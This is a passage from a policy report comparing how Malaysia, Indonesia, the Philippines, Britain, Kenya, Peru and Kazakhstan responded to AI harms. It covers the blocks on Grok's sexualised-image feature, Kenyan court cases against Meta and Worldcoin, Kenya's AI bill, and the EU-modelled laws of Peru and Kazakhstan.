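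The commission does sue large companies. On 25 November it filed two suits against Google for a total of 600 million ringgit (about $145 million) over gambling promotions, scams and other harmful content on YouTube. Xinhua's *Malaysia's internet regulator sues Google LLC over harmful content* (2026) reports that the commission had sent YouTube 74,703 complaints in ten months, and that YouTube did not respond to 4,950 of those about gambling. The commission also had a court injunction covering some of the content. Its case against X would have rested on a few weeks of correspondence about a feature that the company said it had fixed.

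### Fixes for everyone and fixes by location

X's safety team announced the main changes on 14 January, and they differ in geographical reach. One stops the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This block "applies to all users, including paid subscribers", according to a statement quoted in Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), and X set no territorial limit on it. X also restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, again without naming any countries.

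X's other main change was to geoblock some images that Grok generates, which can start from a written request instead of a photograph. Geoblocking switches off a service or feature for users in particular places. According to the German broadcaster DW, X said it was blocking pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

Reporters interpreted the announcement differently. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, applied the territorial limit to photo editing as well, which would mean that almost nothing had changed for people in countries without a relevant law. X's own wording supports the broader reading, that the editing restriction applied everywhere, but Grok did not quite match the announcement. The Washington Times (2026) found that the next day free users could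 still edit pictures through a button on the image, and that the announcement did not mention the standalone Grok site. TechSpot (2026) reports that the limits of 9 January had also left the standalone app unchanged.

Residents of a country with no law on sexualised images of real people still benefit from the editing block, because X chose to apply it everywhere. But X could withdraw the block at any time, and no official there could object. The geoblock does not protect these residents. X also decides which countries the geoblock covers, so a vague old obscenity statute may not be enough to bring a country under it. TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one place where it applies. Creating an intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime there on 6 February, so X had a clear rule to follow.

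The geoblock also depends on where the user is, but the person pictured may live elsewhere. Someone in a country with no rule can generate a picture of a woman in Manila and post it on X, where people in Manila may see it. Her own country's law would not have prevented this. For this kind of image, the places where X leaves the feature on therefore set the safety floor.

Even the Philippine block may have produced only a local fix. According to The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026), xAI agreed to modify the tool for the local market. If the changes applied only there, they did not protect people in Cambodia or Papua New Guinea.

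This is mixed evidence for the de facto Brussels effect, which depends on one version of a product costing less than several. Image filters seem easy to vary by country, and X did vary one. When Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation, it noted that the UK's Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. The editing block did apply worldwide, but so many governments were complaining at once that it is hard to attribute this to any single law, and bad publicity alone could have led to it.

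### Slower investigations elsewhere

Britain had a modern online safety law and a well-staffed regulator, Ofcom, which contacted X five days before Indonesia acted. Britain never blocked Grok, although Trajano's commentary mentions a British ban. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open after nine months, in mid-October, with no provisional decision.

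Ofcom could also have asked a court to order internet providers to block the service. In an October letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety wrote that the court process does not allow particularly fast action, and suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim measures itself (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). But the court's role is a safeguard, because a block also cuts off lawful speech. In February, Ofcom (2026) cited the effect on freedom of expression as a reason not to seek such orders routinely.

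The British Act also had a gap. It covers what users share with one another, search results and pornography, but generally not images that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom therefore concluded in the same update that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. Malaysia's 1998 statute had not stopped its regulator from sending notices to both xAI and X.

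The European Commission and California investigated Grok without blocking it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urged xAI to act immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Later that month, soon after Malaysia had accepted the company's assurances, 35 American attorneys general told xAI that its changes were not enough, MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026) reports. They demanded, among other things, that xAI delete the images Grok had already made and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. In November two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that launching the chatbot without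 safeguards had harmed consumers, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

The blocks were clearly faster, but their effect is harder to judge. X's announcement of 14 January came just after both the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks and the opening of Ofcom's investigation, so the timing doesn't show whether the blocks prompted it. The Philippines offers a slightly better test because it acted after the announcement. Internet providers there were still working on the block when the minister told GMA Network that xAI had been in touch to propose corrective measures. When Fortune asked xAI about the first two bans, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies".

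There is also evidence that the fixes were incomplete. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not give the date or location of Reuters's tests, so they may not show how Grok behaved in Jakarta or Manila.

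One advantage of Ofcom's slower process was that it uncovered a flaw that a regulator waiting for complaints could easily have missed. Ofcom used legal powers to demand information, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it planned an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using its own accounts and devices. Its evidence showed that some accounts with unverified ages could still open pornography on X, which X corrected when Ofcom raised it. The flaw appeared only in particular conditions and was unrelated to the Grok reports that started the case.

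### What a block cannot do

Trajano concludes that "meaningful AI regulation does not need to wait for comprehensive frameworks", which is right for urgent harms. Three governments without an AI law acted within two weeks of Malaysia's first notices, and the countries with newer laws and larger budgets were slower. This doesn't make an AI law unnecessary, and Trajano doesn't claim it does. Trajano also recommends risk assessments, safety-by-design rules for image tools and talks with regulators before a product enters the market, measures that a ministry can hardly impose by blocking a website.

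Blocking also takes away every use of the chatbot, so Malaysians who used Grok to draft letters lost it for twelve days and Indonesians for about three weeks. The people most determined to make abusive pictures have the strongest reason to get around the block, and a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, is usually enough. Trajano warns that bans could push harmful content into less regulated spaces.

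Internet providers can block Grok's own site, but traffic to X is encrypted, so they may be unable to tell a request to the Grok account from an ordinary post. Blocking the account would then require X's cooperation. Pictures made abroad could also still appear on X in all three countries.

The power to block quickly also carries a political risk. A ministry that can block a chatbot in a day without asking a judge can do the same to a news site. Countries with weak courts and a history of censorship may not want to strengthen that power in the name of AI safety.

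The January blocks worked as well as they did because the circumstances were favourable. Victims could see the images, and journalists could test the tool themselves. Grok's owner was known and wanted to return to countries with a combined population of more than 400 million. The governments were also asking for something easy to provide that regulators elsewhere wanted too. A block by the Cayman Islands alone might not have got a reply, and blocking would not work well against an undressing app whose operator nobody can find.

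A block would be harder to use against AI that people depend on. If OpenAI's model gave Kenyan patients poor advice, blocking OpenAI would also take AI Consult away from every clinical officer who used it well. And the government might never learn of the poor advice, because a patient who gets the wrong cream can't tell that a model suggested it. A job applicant can't tell that a screening program rejected them, either. To find such harms, somebody has to test the system, keep records and hand them over when a regulator asks. An AI law is one way to require that, though Ofcom got similar powers from a law about online platforms.

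In November, Malaysia's regulator asked Anthropic, the American developer of the chatbot Claude, for details of a reported effort to influence voters (EconoTimes, *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action*, 2026). Voters may not know that AI wrote the message they are reading, and the regulator needed the company's information before it could decide whether to act. The government is also drafting a bill to regulate AI.

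Blocking Grok did not compensate people whose pictures were already circulating. A British lawmaker is suing xAI over fake sexualised images of her, and said in July that she was seeking an order to stop Grok from making more, according to The Star's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI seeks order to stop Grok* (2026). A woman in Jakarta or Manila with the same complaint would probably have to persuade a local court that it can hear a case against an American company.

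## Suing foreign technology companies in Kenya's courts

Since 2022, Kenyan judges have had to decide several times whether their courts have jurisdiction over a foreign technology company. The two main lines of cases concern Facebook's ranking algorithm and Worldcoin's iris-scanning project. Neither involves a frontier model, but Kenya has no law on liability for AI, so anyone harmed by a chatbot there would have to sue in the same courts under much the same law.

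If an officer at a Penda clinic follows bad advice from AI Consult and harms a patient, the patient can sue for negligence, which Kenyan law took from English common law. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. A suit against Penda would be an ordinary malpractice case, because a clinic clearly owes its patients a duty of care and Penda's managers can look up what the model told the officer.

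A claim against OpenAI would be much harder. The patient would have to persuade a Kenyan court that it has jurisdiction over a company in California. She would also have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who had never used its service, and that the model's advice caused her injury even though the officer could have ignored it. Her lawyers could not easily find out why the model gave that advice. If she won, she would still have to collect the money. Kenya has no statute shielding OpenAI from such a claim, unlike El Salvador, whose law shields some AI developers. Even so, a sensible lawyer would probably tell her to sue only Penda, and the clinic would then pay for a fault in a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

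### Meta and the war in Ethiopia

In November 2021, a group of men followed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, home from his university in Ethiopia and shot him dead. Three weeks earlier, a Facebook post had identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was at war with the government. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), commenters called him a snake and urged readers to act quickly.

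His son, Abrham Meareg, took Meta to Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian living in Kenya who received death threats on Facebook after writing a report on the war, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates constitutional rights. They argue that Facebook's algorithm recommended incitement to users, that Meta failed to take it down, and that the company protects Africans less well than users elsewhere. They want the court to make Meta demote hateful posts, hire enough moderators who speak the right languages, and set up a restitution fund for victims. allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts the fund at $2.4 billion, while Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* puts it at 1.6 billion.

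The petitioners chose Kenya because, by their account, moderators in Nairobi handled Facebook posts from most of sub-Saharan Africa, including Ethiopia. The moderators worked for Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta.

Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to strike out the petition, according to the court's ruling of 3 April 2025 in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). Meta argued that it is a Delaware company with no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, and that its contractor there stopped moderating in March 2023. It also argued that the events happened in Ethiopia, where Kenya's constitution does not apply, and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in California. Finally, Meta argued that nobody could carry out the proposed remedies in Kenya because they concerned its algorithm and moderation practices.

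Justice Mugambi refused to strike out the case against Meta. Kenyan courts strike out only hopeless cases, and Meta's objections rested on disputed facts that needed a trial. The judge held that the High Court's power to enforce the Bill of Rights covers a claim that moderators in Kenya made decisions affecting people's rights in another country. Meta's argument that the case was really a contract dispute did not remove that power.

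Meta could still win on jurisdiction, although Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) describes the ruling as confirming it. Justice Mugambi sent the case to a bench of at least three judges, who will consider, among other questions, how far the court's jurisdiction extends over digital decisions that cross borders. Meta also asked for permission to appeal.

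The ruling does not decide whether Meta owed the petitioners a duty. They base the duty on constitutional rights, including the rights to life, dignity and equality, rather than on negligence. The bench will have to decide how far a platform is accountable when its AI contributes to violations of those rights.

Causation will probably be the hardest part to prove. The petitioners may be able to show from ordinary records that Meta left the posts up, since Abrham Meareg says he reported them, and Meta should have records of when the reports arrived and what its moderators did. For the claim about the algorithm, they would need Meta's ranking data to show how many people saw the posts because Facebook recommended them, and would then have to connect those recommendations to the killers. Meta can argue that the killers did not need Facebook to find a well-known professor in his own town.

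Some evidence has come from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents and told the US Congress that the company was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Nothias notes that the documents became publicly available in October 2023. A person suing an AI developer cannot count on a similar leak.

Former moderators have also sued Meta in Kenya over working conditions and dismissals, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed. In one, the trial court had accepted that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue in Kenya. This link is more durable than the one in the Ethiopian case, because the moderators have left Sama but the advertising continues.

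### Worldcoin's iris scans

Worldcoin, now called World, uses a scanner called the Orb to prove that each account belongs to a different person. Sam Altman, a cofounder of OpenAI, also cofounded Worldcoin's developer, Tools for Humanity. In 2023, thousands of Kenyans crowded into a Nairobi convention centre to be scanned for a promised 7,000 shillings (about $50) in cryptocurrency, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin's Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

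Kenya's data commissioner knew about the scanning for more than a year before the government suspended the project in August 2023, according to Justice Roselyne Aburili's High Court judgment of 5 May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The commissioner's office discovered the scanning in March 2022 and told the company that June to restrict it. In September the company's lawyers replied by email that their clients would continue. The commissioner cancelled the company's registration a month after the suspension. When the commissioner went to court to secure the data already collected, the companies opposed that too (Kenya Law, 2024). In June 2024, after the public prosecutor closed a criminal case, Tools for Humanity announced that it would resume operations.

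The Katiba Institute and four other legal and human-rights groups had meanwhile asked the High Court to intervene, and they won most of what they wanted. Justice Aburili found that the companies had collected iris and face scans without proper registration or an adequate impact assessment, and had sent the data abroad without evidence that the law allowed it. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the data was stored on Amazon servers in South Africa. The judge also found people's consent invalid, partly because the companies had paid for it and partly because they had told people too little. Some Orb operators had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf.

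The Orb had also not been approved as communications equipment, a step that might have stopped the project at the start. Under regulations from 2010, nobody may import or use communications equipment in Kenya until the Communications Authority has approved that type of device. The companies argued that the Orb did not need approval, and the Authority told the court that it had never received an application.

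Most of the obstacles in the Meta case were easier to overcome here. The companies came from the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and they objected that the groups had not served court papers properly. But they had a Kenyan agent, and their Kenyan lawyers had argued the case for months before complaining, so the judge held that they had given up the objection. The Data Protection Act spelled out their duties. Collecting iris scans unlawfully was itself a violation, so the groups did not have to prove what happened to the scans afterwards.

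Justice Aburili also rejected the Kenyan agent's argument that court orders of this kind can bind only public bodies. Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private companies too. Many constitutions restrain only the state, so claimants in those countries could not sue a company this way.

The judge gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision. On 20 January 2026, more than eight months after that deadline, the commissioner's office announced that Tools for Humanity had fully complied, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). It is unclear when the company deleted the data, and the main public evidence that it did is the regulator's statement, though the Katiba Institute accepts the statement and has welcomed the outcome. The company had good reason to comply because it had hoped to return to Kenya.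 The judgment allows World to scan Kenyans again if it registers, carries out a proper impact assessment and stops offering cryptocurrency in exchange for consent.

The people who queued to be scanned got no money from the Worldcoin judgment, and suing individually would not be simple. Three weeks after that ruling, the High Court struck out another data petition because the petitioners had not tried other remedies first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court of Kenya issued ruling in Ndung'u and another v Wachira*. The Katiba Institute avoided this rule because Worldcoin had not collected its data. Only the person whose data is at stake can complain to the commissioner, so the institute had no other remedy to try.

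Someone who does complain to the commissioner may not get compensation either. Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*, reports that the High Court set aside an award of less than $10,000 against a clinic because the clinic had not been given a hearing. The judge also observed that the Data Protection Act gives the commissioner no express power to decide damages. The complaint goes back to the commissioner in January 2027.

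### Applying these rulings to a chatbot

One of Meta's best defences is that other people wrote the posts Facebook's algorithm ranks. OpenAI cannot use that defence if ChatGPT gives a Kenyan user dangerous medical advice, because the chatbot writes its own text.

Jurisdiction might be easier to establish for a patient injured in Nairobi than for a professor killed in Ethiopia, because the patient has a stronger connection to Kenya. But the ruling in the Ethiopian case relies on the moderators in Nairobi, and an AI developer can serve millions of Kenyans without employing anybody there. The patient would then have to rely on the developer's sales, as the former moderators did. Nothias writes that staying unregistered in a country lets companies be "both fully present and strategically absent". If courts accepted Meta's argument, foreign AI developers would have a reason to keep no staff in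 the countries they serve.

OpenAI's terms of service could hardly bind a Penda patient, who has never agreed to them, but they would matter for someone who agreed to them and then asked ChatGPT about a rash at home. Justice Mugambi let a constitutional claim proceed despite Facebook's terms, but he did not settle whether a user with an ordinary contract claim would have to sue in California.

A chatbot's advice may also be harder to trace than a Facebook post. The same question can get different answers, and the developer may have retired the model before the trial. A claimant would need the exact conversation and some evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently.

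Deletion is another remedy that may not transfer well to AI models. Tools for Humanity could erase a file of iris scans, but a developer that trained a model on unlawfully collected data cannot simply take those records out of the model. Reliably removing their influence may require retraining it without them, and a Kenyan court would struggle to make a foreign developer do that.

Collecting damages is the least tested step. Meta says it has no infrastructure in Kenya, so a claimant who won damages might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and that court would examine whether the Kenyan court had jurisdiction. A Kenyan court might instead be able to seize money that local advertisers owe Meta. An order to change an algorithm would be even harder for a Kenyan court to enforce.

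### A petition against high-risk AI

In early 2026, three petitioners argued in the High Court that the state was violating the constitution by letting high-risk AI spread through public services, lending, policing and hiring without an adequate legal framework. They said Kenya's Data Protection Act contains no rules on algorithmic transparency or on discrimination by algorithms. They also warned about deepfakes in the August 2027 general election. They asked the court to make the government publish a draft AI policy framework and, in the meantime, to bar the state from deploying or authorising high-risk systems.

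iAfrica reports that the High Court "issued an order on Feb. 6" in response, which could give the impression that the petitioners had won. In fact Justice Edward Muriithi, sitting in Kerugoya, certified the case as urgent but declined to halt anything. According to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*, the judge thought the request too wide to grant before the government had had a chance to answer. The date also seems to be wrong. Walter (2026), in *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*, reported the refusal on 5 February, and Nairobi Leo gives that as the date of the ruling. Justice Muriithi set a full hearing for 19 February. No outcome seems to have been reported.

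The refusal was reasonable because an order against all high-risk AI could have disrupted useful systems in hospitals and banks whose operators were not in court, and because Kenyan law did not yet define "high-risk". The High Court has been willing to stop a particular system. In March 2026 the National Transport and Safety Authority launched a scheme that used cameras and AI to spot traffic offences and text fines to drivers. JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* reports that the court suspended the scheme, which was run by a Kenyan agency that had to obey the order.

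### Four years without a trial

Cases against foreign companies have moved much more slowly.

| Case | Filed | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, against Meta and Sama | May 2022 | Court of Appeal let it proceed in September 2024 |
| Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute against Meta | December 2022 | High Court refused to strike it out in April 2025; due back in court in November 2026 |
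| 183 moderators against Meta and its contractors | March 2023 | Mediation failed; Court of Appeal let it proceed in September 2024 |
| Katiba Institute and others against Worldcoin's companies | August 2023 | Judgment in May 2025; regulator confirmed deletion in January 2026 |

The parties in the three cases against Meta have spent most of this time arguing over whether Kenya is the right place to hear them. The moderators' lead lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of "buying time" during the mediation. Meta is entitled to contest jurisdiction, and the questions are new. But the delay does the company little harm, and an AI developer might replace its model many times in four years.

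The cases also need backers. Foxglove, a British nonprofit, supports all three suits against Meta, and established legal organisations brought the Worldcoin case. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty screening program is unlikely to have that help. Claimants may also lack the government's support. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

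Courts have still achieved things the regulator could not achieve alone. Worldcoin ignored the commissioner's instructions in 2022 but complied, late, with a judge's order. Litigation also puts facts on the public record. The email in which Worldcoin's lawyers defied the regulator is now in a published judgment, and a Meta lawyer has had to say in a sworn statement what the company does and does not have in Kenya. If the Ethiopian case reaches trial, the petitioners can ask for evidence about the ranking algorithm that no Kenyan regulator has obtained.

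Precedent helps later claimants as well. The Court of Appeal's decision on the moderators binds the High Court. Other High Court judges need not follow the Worldcoin judgment, but it gives them reasons to let public-interest groups sue private technology companies.

These lawsuits do not check an AI system before people use it. The Katiba Institute went to court after thousands of Kenyans had their irises scanned at the convention centre, and the Ethiopian case began after a man had died.

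### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

A bill in Kenya's Senate would add some checks of this kind. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on 19 February 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, whom the president would appoint for a five-year term with Parliament's approval. The commissioner's powers would include inspecting systems, demanding information from providers, summoning witnesses and imposing fines (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026).

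The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. High-risk systems would include those used in health care, education, finance, employment and public administration, so AI Consult would probably count as one. Their providers and deployers would have to assess the risks to safety and human rights before deployment, reduce them, keep documentation and be able to explain how the system reaches its decisions. They would also have to keep records of inputs and outputs for five years, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. iAfrica reports that people could also ask for human review of automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans.

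Deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $38,000), two years in prison, or both. The same maximum penalty applies to using someone's face or voice in harmful AI-generated content without consent, a provision that would have been useful against Grok. Lesser offences, such as obstructing the commissioner, carry maximum penalties of 1 million shillings and six months in prison. Company directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it could also be prosecuted.

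These penalties would not compensate an injured patient, but the duties could help her in court. A provider that had skipped its risk assessment would find it harder to argue that it had been careful, and five years of stored outputs would show what the model had advised.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether high-risk systems would need official approval before release. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved "high-risk" AI deployment* (2026) quotes a clause that would forbid anyone to develop or operate such a system without approval, with up to three years in prison. The Senate's digest describes no approval requirement and gives a maximum sentence of two years, so TechCabal may have seen a different draft. In the digest's version, companies assess their own systems and the commissioner reviews those assessments only for the public sector, so a private clinic chain could assess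 a tool itself and start using it without the commissioner's review.

In *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Gichana (2026) objects that detailed rules are premature for a young industry and would burden small firms. The concern about small firms has some merit, since a start-up with five employees may not be able to afford a human rights assessment for every product. Gichana also argues that the commissioner would duplicate existing regulators, such as the central bank. That may be true of banking, but in health care the Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that AI Consult fell outside its oversight. The bill would also let the commissioner delegate powers to existing regulators, which could reduce the overlap.

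A bigger weakness is that the bill would most affect the companies with the least control over the models. A $38,000 fine could put a Nairobi start-up out of business but would be trivial for Meta or OpenAI. Directors in Nairobi would also have far more reason to fear prison than directors in San Francisco. A foreign developer could ignore a demand for information, as Worldcoin ignored the data commissioner. And although the commissioner's office is supposed to be independent, the president could remove its head on a minister's recommendation, for reasons that include incompetence.

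The bill may not become law soon. It had its first reading on 2 April. In August it was still waiting for its second, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Kenya's parliament. It is also not the government's bill. In March 2025 the minister for information technology promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months, but the ministry has since been consulting on a separate national AI policy. Senators have until the August 2027 election to decide whether to pass Nyamu's bill or wait for the government's.

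## Peru and Kazakhstan adopt laws modelled on the EU's

Peru and Kazakhstan already have AI rules in force that use the EU's risk levels, while a Kenyan Senate bill that borrows them may not pass. Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Peru's detailed regulation took effect on 22 January, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Osterling.

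Peru's Congress passed Law 31814 in 2023, while European legislators were still negotiating the EU's Act. The statute contains little beyond principles, and CELE, a research centre in Buenos Aires, points out that the most important rules are in a decree. The government published that decree, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), in September 2025. Kazakhstan's president signed a single, fuller statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two months later.

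### The three texts compared

| | EU AI Act | Peru | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs | Nearly the same | The ability to imitate human cognitive functions |
| What makes a system high-risk | A listed use, such as hiring or credit, or a safety role in certain products | A similar list of uses | Serious consequences if the system fails or stops |
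| Checks before release | Conformity assessment | Impact assessment, compulsory for public bodies and voluntary for companies | Risk management by the owner; an audit only for systems seeking a place on a "trusted" list |
| Labelling | Chatbots and AI-generated content | Optional, for high-risk systems | All goods and services made with AI, and synthetic media |
| General-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties, plus safety duties for the most capable | Nothing | Nothing |
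| Regulator | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | A secretariat in the prime minister's office | A central government body |
| Fines | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | None of its own | Left to other laws |
| High-risk duties apply from | December 2027 and August 2028 | September 2026 to September 2029, by sector | January 2026 |

The definitions of AI in the two laws are not clear evidence of EU influence. Peru's is almost a translation of the one the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2023, and the EU drew on the same text. Kazakhstan's is closer to the wording of Russia's 2019 AI strategy.

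European influence is much clearer in the banned uses. Both countries prohibit AI that manipulates people, exploits vulnerable people, or infers someone's race, religion or politics from biometric data, although Kazakhstan bans such inference only if the purpose is discrimination. Neither copied the EU's specific ban on building facial-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet, but Kazakhstan bans systems that break its data-protection law, which might cover some of this.

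Both governments also loosened or dropped bans that would limit the state. The EU lets police use real-time facial recognition in public for only a few purposes, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority. Peru allows it for investigating many crimes, including extortion, drug trafficking and illegal mining, and its decree does not require a judge's permission. Kazakhstan left out the bans on real-time facial recognition and on predicting crimes from a person's profile. It bans social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, except where other Kazakh laws permit it.

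Peru added some bans of its own, on autonomous lethal systems in civilian settings and on mass surveillance without a legal basis.

Peru and Kazakhstan both changed the EU's rule on emotion recognition when they adapted it. The EU bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. Peru's decree repeats this almost word for word, including the exception, but classifies the practice as high-risk instead of banning it, so employers may use such software under certain conditions. Kazakhstan bans emotion recognition in all settings unless the person consents or another law allows it, so an employer could ask staff to sign a consent form.

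### High-risk duties

Peru's list of high-risk uses follows the EU's closely. It covers hiring, social benefits and credit scoring, with the EU's exception for detecting fraud. Its four examples from education appear in the same order as the EU's, but Peru applies them only to children and adolescents, so software that ranks university applicants may not be covered. Tools that suggest a diagnosis also count, so a Peruvian clinic using something like AI Consult would be running a high-risk system.

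The clinic would have to tell users beforehand what the system is for, and keep a record of how it works, its data sources and its expected social effects. Its staff would need training and the power to stop or overrule the system. But the clinic would not have to show anyone that the system is safe before using it, because the decree makes the impact assessment voluntary for companies. The secretariat in charge is to promote "recognitions" for companies that do one.

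Public bodies face stricter rules. They must assess the impact of high-risk systems, audit them for security before and during use, and publish the source code of any AI system built with public money. This makes some sense in a country where the state can direct its own agencies more easily than it can inspect private firms, but it does little to protect patients at private clinics.

Kazakhstan's law departs further from the EU's. It treats a system as high-risk if its disruption or termination could cause an emergency or seriously harm the economy, security, users or human life. That test suits a power grid but fits badly with a hiring program that reliably rejects women, which does harm when it works as designed and would cause little harm if it stopped. The EU lists hiring as high-risk for this reason. Owners in Kazakhstan also classify their own systems.

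Kazakhstan copied the EU's description of risk management but, unlike the EU, did not limit the requirement to high-risk systems. Owners must identify known and foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse and take targeted measures throughout the system's life. As written, the law requires even a small shop with a customer-service bot to review its risks at least once a year, though the shop does not have to show the review to anyone.

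### Labels and general-purpose models

Kazakhstan's labelling rules are stricter than the EU's. Users must be told when goods, works or services come from AI. Nobody may distribute synthetic images, audio, video or text that imitates a person or invents an event unless it carries a machine-readable mark and a visible or audible warning. The EU relaxes its deepfake rule for satire and art, but the Kazakh article has no such exception. It also makes the owner of the AI system responsible for informing users.

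In Peru, by contrast, a visible label is one of several ways to inform users of a high-risk system. A deepfake made with an ordinary image tool would probably need no label.

Neither law mentions general-purpose models, which is the biggest omission for a country that imports chatbots. The EU added its rules on these models late, after ChatGPT appeared. Peru's decree came out a month after those rules began to apply, so its drafters could have copied them but did not. Leaving them out may have been realistic, since a secretariat in Lima could hardly expect OpenAI to send it technical documents. But the omission also means that a clinic in Peru must record the data sources of a model whose developer has no duty to disclose them there.

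Kazakhstan's law defines an AI model as a software product for "specialized tasks", and an AI system as something that runs on such models. Read literally, this might exclude a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. A court would probably avoid that result. But the law also prohibits AI systems with the functional capability to create content that Kazakh law forbids, and users can get almost any capable chatbot to produce some. If chatbots count as AI systems, officials who read the ban literally could use it against almost any chatbot they disliked.

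The Kazakh law contains one rule aimed at model developers, who may train on copyrighted works only if the author has not objected in machine-readable form. The idea comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The EU AI Act supports the directive's rule by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. Kazakhstan has no such requirement, so an author there would struggle to discover that a developer had ignored an objection.

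### Regulators and penalties

Suppose a bank in Lima uses AI to refuse a loan. Since 10 September 2026, the applicant has been entitled to know in advance that the bank uses such a system and, if the decision affects her human rights, to get an explanation she can understand. The bank might dispute that refusing a loan affects her human rights. If it ignores her, she can report it through a government website. The secretariat can ask the bank for information and send it recommendations, but to have the bank punished it must pass the case to another authority, such as the consumer-protection agency or the data-protection office, which would have to find a breach of the laws it enforces.

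A bill in Peru's Congress would make breaches of the AI law and its decree punishable under the existing rules for each sector. The proposal suggests that such breaches are not clearly punishable now.

Kazakhstan's AI law leaves penalties to other statutes and compensation to the Civil Code. The president signed a companion law amending several of those statutes at the same time, Tengrinews reports in *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*. An applicant in Almaty can also ask for an explanation and for the data behind the decision, but what she gets depends partly on the user agreement, which the company writes.

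In both countries, the body that supervises AI is also responsible for promoting it. Peru's statute is called a law to promote the use of AI. The EU's AI Office has a similar double role, but independent courts and 27 national governments oversee it.

Neither country seems to have reported a fine or a court ruling under its new rules yet. This is unsurprising in Peru, where the duties on companies are less than three months old. Public bodies there have started to comply, at least on paper. Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, which tracks such measures, records that the pension office adopted an AI policy in 2026 that covers all its staff and includes a management system for AI. It records that Osinergmin, the energy regulator, also adopted an AI policy. In May the government published a national AI strategy for 2026–2030, within the decree's deadline.

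### What a copied text leaves behind

The EU Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these into tests that engineers can run. Peru uses international standards instead. Its public bodies must use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, when they develop systems, and the secretariat promotes it to companies. The standard is useful, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI work rather than how well each system performs, so an organisation could follow it carefully and still buy a diagnostic tool that misses strokes.

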